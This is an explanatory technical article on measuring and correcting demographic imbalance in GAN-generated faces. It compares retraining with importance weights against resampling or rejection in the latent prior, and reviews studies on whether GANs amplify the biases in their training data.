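# Debiasing generative adversarial networks by retraining or by resampling the latent prior

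## How a GAN turns noise into faces, and what balanced output means

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new examples resembling those in its training set. A GAN trained on photographs of faces produces faces of people who do not exist. If most of the photographs show one group of people, most of the generated faces will show that group too. Researchers debias a GAN by correcting those proportions, either by training the network further on reweighted or balanced data, or by keeping the network as it is and changing the random numbers that go into it.

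The design comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. It has two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent code, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The latent code comes from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the latent prior, usually a Gaussian. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training pushes both networks on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

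$$\min_G\,\max_D\,\left\{\int p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log D(x)\,dx+\int p(z)\,\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\,dz\right\}$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this value, so that real images score near 1 and generated ones near 0. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower the value, so that generated images score as real. If $p_G$ is the distribution of generated images, the best discriminator for a fixed generator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the game is optimal when $p_G = p_{\text{data}}$ and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

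A GAN with unbalanced output is not necessarily faulty. If 90% of the training faces are women's, a generator at the optimum produces 90% women, because the discriminator could detect any other proportion. Real training only approximates the optimum. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) point out in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* that the two networks can oscillate or fail to converge, and the resulting generator may then miss part of the training distribution.

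### Where the group shares come from

Let $h(x)$ be the group to which an image $x$ belongs, for instance by perceived gender. In the basic design each latent code leads to one image and hence to one group. The space of latent codes therefore divides into regions, one for each group, and a group's share of the output is the probability that the prior assigns to its region:

$$p_a = \Pr_{z\sim p(z)}\big[h(G(z))=a\big] = \int p(z)\,\mathbf{1}\big[h(G(z))=a\big]\,dz$$

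For example, suppose the latent code is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the generator produces a man's face whenever that number exceeds 1.28. This happens about 10% of the time, so about 10% of the faces are men's. To get an even split, one can either change the generator so that its threshold is 0, or keep the generator and draw the code from a Gaussian centred on 1.28.

Changing the generator means retraining it to change its weights. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) does this, using importance weights to make some training examples count more than others. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) instead changes the distribution of latent codes, because retraining is expensive and needs the original training data and settings, which people outside the organisation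 that built the model often lack. However, resampling the latent prior can only produce images that the generator can already make. If no latent code yields an elderly woman with glasses, resampling cannot produce one, but retraining can if the new data contain such faces.

A conditional GAN takes the desired group as an input, but fairness research has mostly set such models aside. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) list several reasons in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Conditional GANs need large labelled training sets, which are scarce. Their image quality and labels are unreliable, and the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

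### Equal shares, equal quality and independence

Most of this research aims at equal representation, meaning that every group of the chosen sensitive attribute appears equally often in the output. For gender with two categories, the target is 50/50. The attribute is perceived, since a generated face has no gender or race beyond what people see in it. The mathematics does not require a uniform target. Choi and colleagues define the target by a reference set, which could instead match a country's census, though their experiments use balanced references.

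Output can be balanced on each attribute separately and still leave out whole groups. If half the faces are young women and half are old men, gender and age are both balanced, but there are no old women or young men. Preventing this requires balancing the combinations of attributes, and $m$ two-valued attributes have $2^m$ combinations.

Equal image quality is a separate aim, because a generator could produce Black and white faces in equal numbers and still render one group worse. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained generators on sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% or 20% Black, with the rest white. When paid annotators compared images from two generators, they preferred the one trained on more white faces, by a narrow margin that often exceeded the error bounds. This preference is hard to attribute to the GAN, because the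 same annotators also rated real photographs of white people above real photographs of Black people.

Some researchers want something different again, namely that a label be independent of the sensitive attribute. Here the generator produces data together with labels, such as a loan applicant and a decision, and the purpose is to train a classifier on them. Choi and colleagues describe two earlier systems, FairGAN and Fairness GAN, in these terms. The condition for a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ with two values each is

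$$\Pr(y=1 \mid a=0) = \Pr(y=1 \mid a=1)$$

Independence neither implies equal representation nor follows from it. A synthetic set of 90 men and 10 women satisfies independence if half of each group is approved, even though the set is unbalanced. A balanced set of 50 men and 50 women violates independence if 40 of the men and 20 of the women are approved.

### Measuring imbalance

A generator attaches no group labels to its images, so somebody has to count. At the volumes involved this means an attribute classifier, whose mistakes feed into every share it reports. Given the measured shares $\hat p_a$ and the target shares $\bar p_a$, the fairness discrepancy (FD) of Choi and colleagues is the Euclidean distance between them:

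$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \bar p - \hat p \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a (\bar p_a - \hat p_a)^2}$$

In their general definition, the shares are the classifier's average probabilities over the reference images and over the generated images. If the classifier instead gives each image a single label, these averages are the proportions of images with each label. Teo and colleagues use the uniform distribution instead of a reference set.

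Tan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution. With $k$ groups it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, u) = \sum_a \hat p_a \ln\frac{\hat p_a}{1/k}$$

For a 90/10 split the two measures work out as follows, with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{(0.5-0.9)^2+(0.5-0.1)^2} = \sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.566$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

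| Split between two groups | FD | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| 90/10 | 0.566 | 0.368 |
| 75/25 | 0.354 | 0.131 |
| 60/40 | 0.141 | 0.020 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures fall to zero as the groups become balanced. For two groups near balance, KL is roughly the square of FD, so the same improvement gives different percentage reductions. Moving the split from 75/25 to 60/40, for example, cuts FD by 60% and KL by 85%. Percentages from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable until they are converted back into group shares. Neither measure shows which group is overrepresented, because 60/40 and 40/60 score the same.

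Unlike FD, KL can separate the imbalance within each attribute from the association between attributes, which is the problem when half the faces are young women and half are old men. For two attributes together, the KL divergence from uniform equals the sum of their separate divergences plus their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one attribute helps to predict the other. For FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr used to train many face GANs, Tan and colleagues report a divergence below 0.000001 for gender, 0.034 for age, and 0.093 for the two together. The remaining 0.059, well over half of the combined divergence, comes from the association between age and gender, and balancing each attribute separately might not remove it.

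### Measuring image quality

A debiasing method that ruins the pictures is of little use, so papers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) next to a fairness measure. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. One passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network that had learned to classify everyday objects, and records the activations of a late layer. Let $m$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance of those activations for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ the same for the real ones. If one treats both clouds of points as Gaussian, the squared distance between them is

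$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Heusel and colleagues estimated the generated side from 50,000 images. Lower is better.

When FID is used to evaluate debiasing, the score depends on which real images the output is compared with. Suppose the real set is 90/10, the generator's output is 50/50, and every generated image is flawless. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average features of the two groups, the means of the two sets differ by $0.4(\mu_A-\mu_B)$, so FID is at least $0.16\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$. Balancing the output therefore worsens the score. Choi and colleagues avoided this by computing FID against a balanced set of real faces. Even so, they warn that the metric may give a better score to a model with little or no bias correction, because such a model learns from more data and has slightly better visual quality.

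FID is also a coarse measure. The three generators of Maluleke and colleagues scored 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68, and these scores do not reflect the preferences their annotators expressed. FID also depends on the network used to extract image features. Nowinowski and Krawiec mention growing criticism of its reliance on a network trained on object photographs, and they also computed it with an untrained network. One change to a face GAN lowered ordinary FID by about a fifth, from 3.90 to 3.15, but lowered the untrained version by about four fifths, from 79.3 to 14.1. Small differences in FID between debiasing methods therefore deserve little weight.

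### Exact balance by rejection

Rejection sampling can balance a trained GAN without further training, and the balance is exact if the group labels are correct. The sampler draws a latent code, generates the image, looks up its group $a$, and keeps the code with a probability $c_a$ that depends only on the group. *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (2022) gives the general rule for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another, which is to accept each sample with probability proportional to the ratio of the wanted density to the available one.

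The codes that survive have the density

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)\,c_{h(G(z))}}{\sum_b p_b c_b}$$

and group $a$ has the share $p_a c_a/\sum_b p_b c_b$ among them. The shares are equal when $c_a$ is proportional to $1/p_a$. Since no probability can exceed 1, the least wasteful choice is $c_a = p_{\min}/p_a$, where $p_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest group. For a 90/10 split one keeps every image of the smaller group and one in nine of the larger.

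Now look at the codes within a single group. There $c_a$ is a constant, and it cancels:

$$q(z \mid a) = \frac{p(z)\,c_a}{p_a c_a} = \frac{p(z)}{p_a} = p(z \mid a)$$

Rejection keeps the same mix of ages, hairstyles and flaws among the men, and among the women, as in the original output. Other changes to the prior do not guarantee this. In the toy case above, women with a latent code below −1 make up 17.6% of all women, both under the original prior and after rejection. Moving the centre of the Gaussian to 1.28 also gives a 50/50 split, but it cuts their share to 2.3%. If the codes below −1 happened to produce women over seventy, the shift would balance gender while removing most women of that age. Tan and colleagues guard against such side effects by adding a penalty for changes in the other attributes within each group. Under exact rejection that penalty is zero. Of all the priors that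 give equal shares, the one from rejection has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

The same cancellation also limits the method. If the generator renders the rarer group badly, rejection produces more bad images of that group. If all its images of men show the same few faces, those faces will appear more often.

The obvious objection to balancing a set by discarding surplus images is that it can require generating far more images than are kept. On average it takes $n/p$ draws to collect $n$ images of a group with share $p$. Maluleke and colleagues put the share of Black faces at 4%, both in FFHQ and in the output of a GAN trained on it. Collecting 500 such faces therefore takes about $500/0.04 = 12{,}500$ draws, with a standard deviation of about 550. Those draws also supply enough other faces for a balanced set of 1,000, half Black and half everyone else, leaving about 11,500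 images to discard. Combinations of attributes can be rarer still. A subgroup with a 1% share needs 50,000 draws on average for the same 500 images, and *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) points out that one more image with a rare combination may require generating a very large number of others.

Running a GAN and then a classifier 12,000 times is acceptable for building a dataset once, but it is a poor way to generate single images on demand. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) reports that rejection took over 12 hours to produce 1,000 images of under-represented groups such as Indian and Black people. Any more sophisticated scheme for resampling the prior can at best match rejection on group shares and on fidelity within groups, so its main advantage has to be that it needs fewer draws.

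### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also starts from noise, but it makes an image in many steps, while a GAN needs a single pass. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) describes a forward process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to training images, and a network that learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) notes that this repetition makes diffusion slower. It also increases the computation needed for rejection, since at 50 steps per image, 12,500 draws require 625,000 passes through the network. But each step also leaves a partly finished image, which a method can inspect and push towards one group or another before the picture is complete.

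GANs are still used where speed matters. According to *MelShield* (2026), GANs and diffusion models are the dominant ways to produce the final sound wave in speech synthesis. Nowinowski and Krawiec describe how developers use adversarial training to compress diffusion models into samplers that need only one or a few steps.

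## Do GANs copy or amplify the imbalance in their training data?

Real training only approximates the optimum, so the group shares in a GAN's output can differ from those in its training set. If a group makes up 20% of the training faces but only 15% of the output, the GAN has amplified the imbalance, and the training data account for only part of it. Researchers have compared the two shares in several face GANs and disagree on whether the output is more skewed than the training data, equally skewed or less skewed.

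### Training sets with known shares

Maluleke and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because they set the share of each race in the training data themselves. They drew three sets of Black and white faces from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces labelled by race, gender and age. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a variant of the face GAN StyleGAN2 for limited data, on each set. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then labelled the perceived race of each face in a random sample of 1,000 images from each generator. Workers did the same for a generator trained on FFHQ, whose racial shares were estimated from a labelled sample of 1,000 photographs.

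| Training set | Black share in training | Black share in output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% Black, 80% white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| 50% Black, 50% white | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 80% Black, 20% white | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

The shares are calculated only from images labelled either Black or white. Every training share is within the margin of error of the output share, and Maluleke and colleagues conclude that the generators preserve the racial composition of their data. For the two unbalanced FairFace sets, the smaller group's share was slightly larger in the output than in training, but by less than the margin of error. The experiment would have detected a fall from 20% to 17%, but might have missed a fall to 18%.

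The counts exclude images that workers assigned to another race or whose race they could not determine. These made up about a third of the 3,000 images from the FairFace generators, even though those generators were trained only on Black and white faces. Bad rendering probably explains some of the exclusions, since workers could not determine the race in 41% of the quarter of images ranked lowest for quality. If the images of undetermined race came mostly from one group, the true shares differ from those in the table.

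### How large is the amplification that Tan and colleagues report?

Tan and colleagues concluded instead that StyleGAN2 amplifies the imbalance in its training data. They used classifiers to measure seven attributes in FFHQ and in 10,000 images from the unmodified generator. For all seven, the KL divergence from uniform was higher in the generated images than in FFHQ. For the attribute "Black", it rose from 0.576 to 0.603.

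Converting these KL divergences into shares requires the base of the logarithm, which can be worked out from the paper's results. The smallest non-zero divergence in the paper is 0.00000002, for white faces after its correction of the latent distribution. In 10,000 images, the smallest possible imbalance is 5,001 to 4,999. That split has a divergence of 0.00000002 with natural logarithms and 0.000000029 in base 2, so the logarithms must be natural. Solving the KL formula for the smaller group's share then gives 2.5% Black faces in FFHQ and 1.8% in the output. The other attributes convert in the same way, assuming that the same group is the smaller one in both FFHQ and the output.

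| Attribute | KL, FFHQ | KL, StyleGAN2 | Smaller group, FFHQ | Smaller group, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| White | 0.042 | 0.057 | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.059 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| Gender | 0.0000009 | 0.002 | 49.9% | 46.8% |

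The share of Black faces falls by 0.7 percentage points, so more than a quarter of the expected Black faces are missing. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the sampling error on 1.8% of 10,000 images is about ±0.3 points.

The FFHQ experiment of Maluleke and colleagues could not have detected a change this small. In the figures of Tan and colleagues, Black faces fall from 3.7% to 2.6% of all Black and white faces, a drop well within the experiment's margin of ±1.7 points. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other on FFHQ. The findings of Tan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the results from the controlled sets. If a racial group at 20% shrank as much as the people with eyeglasses did, to 16.5%, its share would lie outside the interval that Maluleke and colleagues measured.

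### GANs less biased than their data

Teo and colleagues, by contrast, found that two GANs trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, were less biased than the dataset itself over a range of attributes. They used a classifier to estimate each attribute's share of the output and corrected the estimates for the classifier's known error rates. The two GANs, StyleGAN2, which is built from convolutions, and StyleSwin, which uses the transformer architecture, did not differ significantly in bias.

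The output was still far from balanced. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 images from each generator, and 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 65.6% of the StyleSwin faces were women's. The finding is also hard to reconcile with a general tendency to drop minorities, because StyleGAN2 amplified imbalance when Tan and colleagues measured it against FFHQ but reduced it when Teo and colleagues measured it against CelebA-HQ.

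### Why the studies disagree

Classifier errors are one possible explanation for the measured amplification. They can create false amplification only if their rates differ between real and generated images, because equal error rates make the gap between the two sets look smaller. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of real non-Black faces as Black, but only 0.3% of generated ones. The measured Black share then falls by about 0.7 points even if the true share is the same, which matches the entire change that Tan and colleagues report. They acknowledge that their classifiers may be biased or wrong, but assume the classifiers are good enough.

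Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, explain why some attributes are especially prone to this. They trained diffusion models and a GAN called BigGAN on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, and generated 10,000 images from each model. One classifier labelled both the output and a held-out part of the real data. They defined the shift for an attribute $C$ as

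$$B_{\text{shift}}(C) = \left|P^{\text{gen}}(C) - P^{\text{val}}(C)\right|$$

where both terms are shares according to the classifier. The classifier gives each image a score and labels it by whether the score lies above a boundary. If every score in the output moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and the density of scores at the boundary is $f$, the measured share changes by roughly $f\varepsilon$. With a density of 0.01, a shift of one unit moves about 1% of the images across. With a density of 0.1 it moves about 10%, although the faces have changed no more than before.

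Zhang and colleagues divided the attributes into two kinds, using a density of 0.01 as the cutoff. "Smiling" and "young" lie on a spectrum, with many faces near the boundary, while "male" and "eyeglasses" are clear-cut, with few faces near it. In the large diffusion model, the average shift fell as low as 0.71 points for the clear-cut attributes, but only to 3.25 points for those on a spectrum. This difference fits the results for smiling and age in the table above, where smiling changed by far the most, at 11 points, and age came second. It does not explain why eyeglasses, a clear-cut attribute, changed by 3.6 points.

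BigGAN had considerably larger shifts than the large diffusion model, even though its images scored almost as well for quality. This is evidence that GANs distort shares, but not that they amplify imbalance, because the measure takes absolute values and so counts a shift towards balance the same as a shift away from it.

Human labels also depend on where people draw the line between categories. Guo, Zhu and Huang (2022), in *Are GANs Biased?*, selected 400 real and generated faces, half with lighter skin and half with darker. When crowd workers labelled the same images, the majority vote classed 64% as lighter. Many of the disagreements were over faces in the middle of the skin-tone scale. Gender labels for FFHQ also vary. Tan and colleagues' classifier split the set almost exactly in half, while Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, cite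 labels that class 55.3% of it as female. The difference between these two labellings is larger than the 3-point amplification in gender.

The generation of GAN also matters, and the strongest evidence for amplification comes from older models. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained DCGAN, an early and simple design, and the more advanced ProGAN on 17,245 small headshots of engineering professors at American universities. Crowd workers judged 24% of the real faces to be non-white, but only 1.3% of DCGAN's faces and 11.3% of ProGAN's. Jain and colleagues attribute the loss to mode collapse, in which a generator covers only part of the variety in its data. Latent codes that would lead to a rare group seldom come up in training, so the generator gets little feedback on them and rarely learns to produce that group.

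These samples were small, with 50 real photographs and 150 images from each GAN. The 24% for the real photographs therefore has a margin of about ±12 points, so it is clear that DCGAN amplified the imbalance but much less clear that ProGAN did. When a commercial classifier was run on 5,000 images per source, it found 16.5% women among the real professors and 11.8% in DCGAN's output, while ProGAN's share was only 1.7 points below the real one. A third model, AdaGAN, was designed to reduce mode collapse but had the lowest share of women, 3.9%, though its images were so poor that the classifier could not assign a gender to 11.8% of them.

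Even when the training data are balanced, their size and composition can unbalance a GAN's output. Perera and Patel trained StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces. The output stayed close to evenly split between Black and white faces at every size, but it was noticeably unbalanced by gender with 300 or 700 training images. When seven age groups had equal shares of the training set, people aged 11 to 20 and people over 60 were underrepresented in the output at every size.

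Perera and Patel also found that diffusion models drifted further than GANs from the shares in their training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. Model size may explain the disagreement. Perera and Patel used a lightweight diffusion model, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues a small diffusion model shifted about as much as BigGAN.

There is good evidence that early GANs such as DCGAN strongly amplify the imbalance in their training data. For StyleGAN2, the reported changes in race and gender proportions are a few percentage points at most, their direction varies between studies, and differences in labelling are large enough to produce them.

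### Truncation

There is a common sampling setting that clearly does amplify imbalance. StyleGAN2 first converts the latent code $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, from which it builds the image. Truncation pulls $w$ towards its average $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \gamma\,(w - \bar w)$$

At $\gamma=1$ the codes are unchanged, and at $\gamma=0$ every image has the same code and shows the average face. Developers use values in between because codes near the average give cleaner images. Maluleke and colleagues found that crowd workers preferred images at $\gamma=0.5$ to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

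Truncation also reduces diversity. In the FFHQ-trained generator's output, the share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at $\gamma=0.5$, while the share of white faces rose. Truncation increases the share of whichever group is in the majority, so in the generator trained on 80% Black faces, it increased the share of Black faces. Maluleke and colleagues confirmed the trend by running a race classifier on 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels. The classifier agreed with the human labels 84% of the time.

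Truncation is itself a change of prior, because it leaves the generator's weights alone and draws the codes from a narrower distribution. If $w$ has $n$ dimensions and density $p_W$, the density after truncation, for $\gamma>0$, is

$$q(w') = \gamma^{-n}\, p_W\!\left(\bar w + \frac{w'-\bar w}{\gamma}\right)$$

The earlier example, in which a Gaussian code above 1.28 gives a man's face, shows why a minority's share shrinks. At $\gamma=0.5$ the original code has to exceed 2.56, and the share of men falls from 10% to 0.5%. For a group that starts at 4%, the same calculation gives about 0.02%, or roughly one face in 4,000. Real intermediate codes are not Gaussian, but this simple model does predict a fall from 4% to none in 1,000 images.

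Truncation can also undo a correction. In the example, centring the Gaussian on 1.28 raises the share of men to 50%, but then truncating towards the old average of 0 with $\gamma=0.5$ returns it to 10%. Truncating towards the new centre preserves the even split.

Even mild truncation would distort a comparison between output and training data. In the Gaussian example, $\gamma=0.93$ reduces a group from 2.5% to 1.8%, the same change that Tan and colleagues measured for Black faces. But they describe drawing codes directly from the model's original distribution, so truncation probably doesn't explain their result.

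### Does the smaller group look worse?

Maluleke and colleagues also ranked all 3,000 images from their three FairFace generators by perceived quality, using 54,000 pairwise judgements they had collected. After adjusting for the number of faces of each race in each generator's images, they found that 42% of the 50 best white faces came from the generator trained on 80% white faces and 22% from the one trained on 20%. Of the 50 best Black faces, 45% came from the generator trained on 80% Black faces and 17% from the one trained on 20%. These differences nearly vanished among the best 500 faces of each race, so a larger share of the training data seems to improve the best images of a race but have little effect on the rest.

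The workers' preference for white faces in real photographs is large enough to explain most of their preference between generators, leaving little to attribute to the GANs themselves. When comparing real photographs, they chose the image of the white person as better 55.2% of the time. If they treated generated faces the same way and had no other preference, the generator trained on 80% white faces would beat the one trained on 20% in about 53.1% of comparisons. The actual figure was 53.9%, with a margin of 1 point. The results for the other two pairings also match this calculation within their margins.

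Guo and colleagues tried to remove such preferences from their measure. They divided the rate at which workers mistook StyleGAN2 faces for real ones by the rate at which workers recognised real photographs as real. In their first experiment, the score was 0.40 for darker faces and 0.55 for lighter ones, a significant gap. The gap disappeared when workers also had to answer a question about eye colour, which forced them to look closely. It was not significant in either version of a repeat experiment that paid workers three times as much. A significant gap returned when the question was about gender instead of eye colour.

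Two other studies avoid human judgement. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) compared faces from a StyleGAN trained on CelebA, where over 58% of the faces are women's, with their nearest neighbours in a feature space. The faces with high fidelity were mostly women's and the outliers mostly men's. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that StyleGAN3's discriminator gives systematically lower realness scores to faces from some racial groups, especially Black men, in a way that does not simply mirror the colours in the training data. Because a generator learns from its discriminator's scores, this bias could disadvantage a group in training beyond the effect of its small numbers, but low scores alone do not establish that the generator produces fewer or worse faces of that group.

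## Reweighting the training data with a small balanced set

Most of the imbalance in a GAN's output comes from its training set, so a natural remedy is to give the majority's images less weight during training and the minority's more. Doing this directly requires a group label for every image, which large photo collections seldom have. Choi and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a large biased set of images and a small reference set with the desired group shares, and labeling each image only by the set it came from. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) note in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that other researchers have since extended the method many times. Teo et al. (2023), in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, start from the same two kinds of data but adapt a trained GAN instead of reweighting.

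### The weighted loss

Training a generative model means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of some loss $\ell(x,\theta)$ over images $x$. Here the average should run over the reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, but there are too few reference images to estimate it well. Choi and colleagues therefore rewrite it as an average over the biased distribution $p_{\text{bias}}$:

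$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(x,\theta)] = \int p_{\text{bias}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)}\,\ell(x,\theta)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{bias}}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,\theta)]$$

The ratio $w(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{bias}}(x)$ is the importance weight. If a kind of image is five times as common in the reference distribution as in the biased one, each such image gets a weight of five. The identity holds only if every kind of image in the reference distribution also occurs in the biased one, since reweighting cannot add missing images.

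In a GAN the weight multiplies the discriminator's loss on real images. With the original GAN objective, the discriminator then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{bias}}}[w(x)\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

and the best discriminator for a fixed generator becomes

$$D^*(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p_{\text{bias}}(x)}{w(x)\,p_{\text{bias}}(x)+p_G(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

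Training on unlimited reference images would give the same discriminator, so the generator's optimum moves from $p_{\text{bias}}$ to $p_{\text{ref}}$. The generator's loss needs no weights because it depends only on generated images.

### A classifier that estimates the weights

Nobody can write down the density of photographs, but the weight needs only a ratio of two densities, and an ordinary classifier can estimate that. Suppose there are $m_{\text{ref}}$ reference images and $m_{\text{bias}}$ biased ones, and a classifier $c(x)$ estimates the probability that image $x$ came from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is

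$$c(x) = \frac{m_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{m_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+m_{\text{bias}}\,p_{\text{bias}}(x)}$$

and solving for the ratio gives

$$w(x) = \frac{m_{\text{bias}}}{m_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart, then uses the formula to compute a weight for every image in the biased set. Every reference image gets a weight of 1. In the second, it pools the sets and trains the GAN on random batches, multiplying each real image's loss by its weight. The weights stay fixed during this phase, so any error in them persists to the end of training.

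### The 90/10 case

Suppose women make up 90% of the biased set and men 10%, while the reference set is evenly split. Choi and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases under two assumptions. Within each group, the two sets have the same distribution of images, so the men in the biased set look like the men in the reference set. And the groups do not overlap, so every possible image belongs to exactly one of them. If group $k$ has the share $r_k$ in the reference set and $s_k$ in the biased set, everything about an image except its group then cancels out of the ratio:

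$$w(x) = \frac{r_k\,p(x\mid k)}{s_k\,p(x\mid k)} = \frac{r_k}{s_k}$$

A woman's photograph gets the weight $0.5/0.9\approx 0.556$ and a man's gets $0.5/0.1=5$. Each group now carries half of the total weight.

Unequal weights make the training set less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the size of an unweighted sample that would give about the same precision. The formula, as in WeightIt's *Compute effective sample size of weighted sample*, a help page for a statistics package, is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. As a fraction of the original set, this comes to

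$$\frac{1}{0.9\times 0.556^2+0.1\times 5^2} = \frac{1}{2.78} = 36\%$$

That is still better than discarding surplus women until the groups match, which would keep only 20% of the images. But the gain comes entirely from keeping the extra photographs of women. The men's half of the loss is still computed from the same few photographs, each now counted five times.

Choi and colleagues' code includes an exponent $\alpha$ that softens the weights by replacing $w$ with $w^\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ applies the full correction, while $\alpha=0$ weights every image equally. In the 90/10 case, $\alpha=0.5$ raises the men's share of the total weight from 10% to 25% and keeps the effective sample size at 80% of the dataset.

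The theorem itself gives the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach when it tries to tell the two sets apart. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. When the two sets count equally, the minimum is

$$H^* = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left[r_k\ln\frac{r_k}{r_k+s_k}+s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{r_k+s_k}\right]$$

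For the 90/10 case this is 0.591, against 0.693 for a classifier that always answers "50%". Even the best classifier is therefore unsure about most images. It gives a woman's photograph a 36% chance of coming from the reference set and a man's an 83% chance. The same formulas give the values for other splits:

| Biased set | Weight, majority | Weight, minority | Effective sample size | Lowest cross-entropy |
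|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 64% | 0.642 |
| 90/10 | 0.556 | 5 | 36% | 0.591 |
| 99/1 | 0.505 | 50 | 4% | 0.500 |

In the 90/10 case, Choi and colleagues' classifier reached 0.605, about 86% of the possible improvement over guessing. The weights could still be some way off. The excess of 0.014 is the average KL divergence between the correct and estimated probabilities, and by Pinsker's inequality it allows a typical error of up to about 0.08 in the probability. Dividing by $1-c(x)$ magnifies such errors most for the images with the largest weights. For a man's photograph, a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.83 gives a weight of 3, and a probability of 0.92 gives a weight of about 11.

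The theorem can serve as a check only if the true group shares are already known. It also doesn't establish whether a GAN trained with the weights will be balanced, which requires an experiment.

### Results on CelebA

Choi and colleagues trained BigGAN on subsets of CelebA in three settings. Two used gender as the attribute, with 90% or 80% women, and the third used the combination of gender and hair colour, which makes four groups. Um and Suh (2023) rebuilt these sets by the same recipe in *A Fair Generative Model Using LeCam Divergence*. Their 90/10 set has 67,507 images, and their four-group set has 60,000, of which 85% show people whose hair is not black. According to Choi and colleagues' code, the reference sets were 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the biased set.

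The first of three baselines was trained on the pooled sets with equal weights. The second was a conditional GAN that took the source set as an input, so that after training it could generate images like those in the reference set. The third was trained on the reference set alone and produced no recognisable images.

Compared with equal weighting, reweighting lowered the fairness discrepancy (FD) by an average of 49.3% in the 90/10 setting, 23.9% in the 80/20 setting and 32.5% with four groups, but slightly reduced image quality. With two groups, FD is proportional to the distance between the minority's share and 50%, so lowering FD by 49.3% roughly halves that distance. With a 10% reference set, the pooled data contain 13.6% men. If the equally weighted GAN reproduces that share, halving the distance raises it to about 32%, which is a large improvement but still well short of equal representation.

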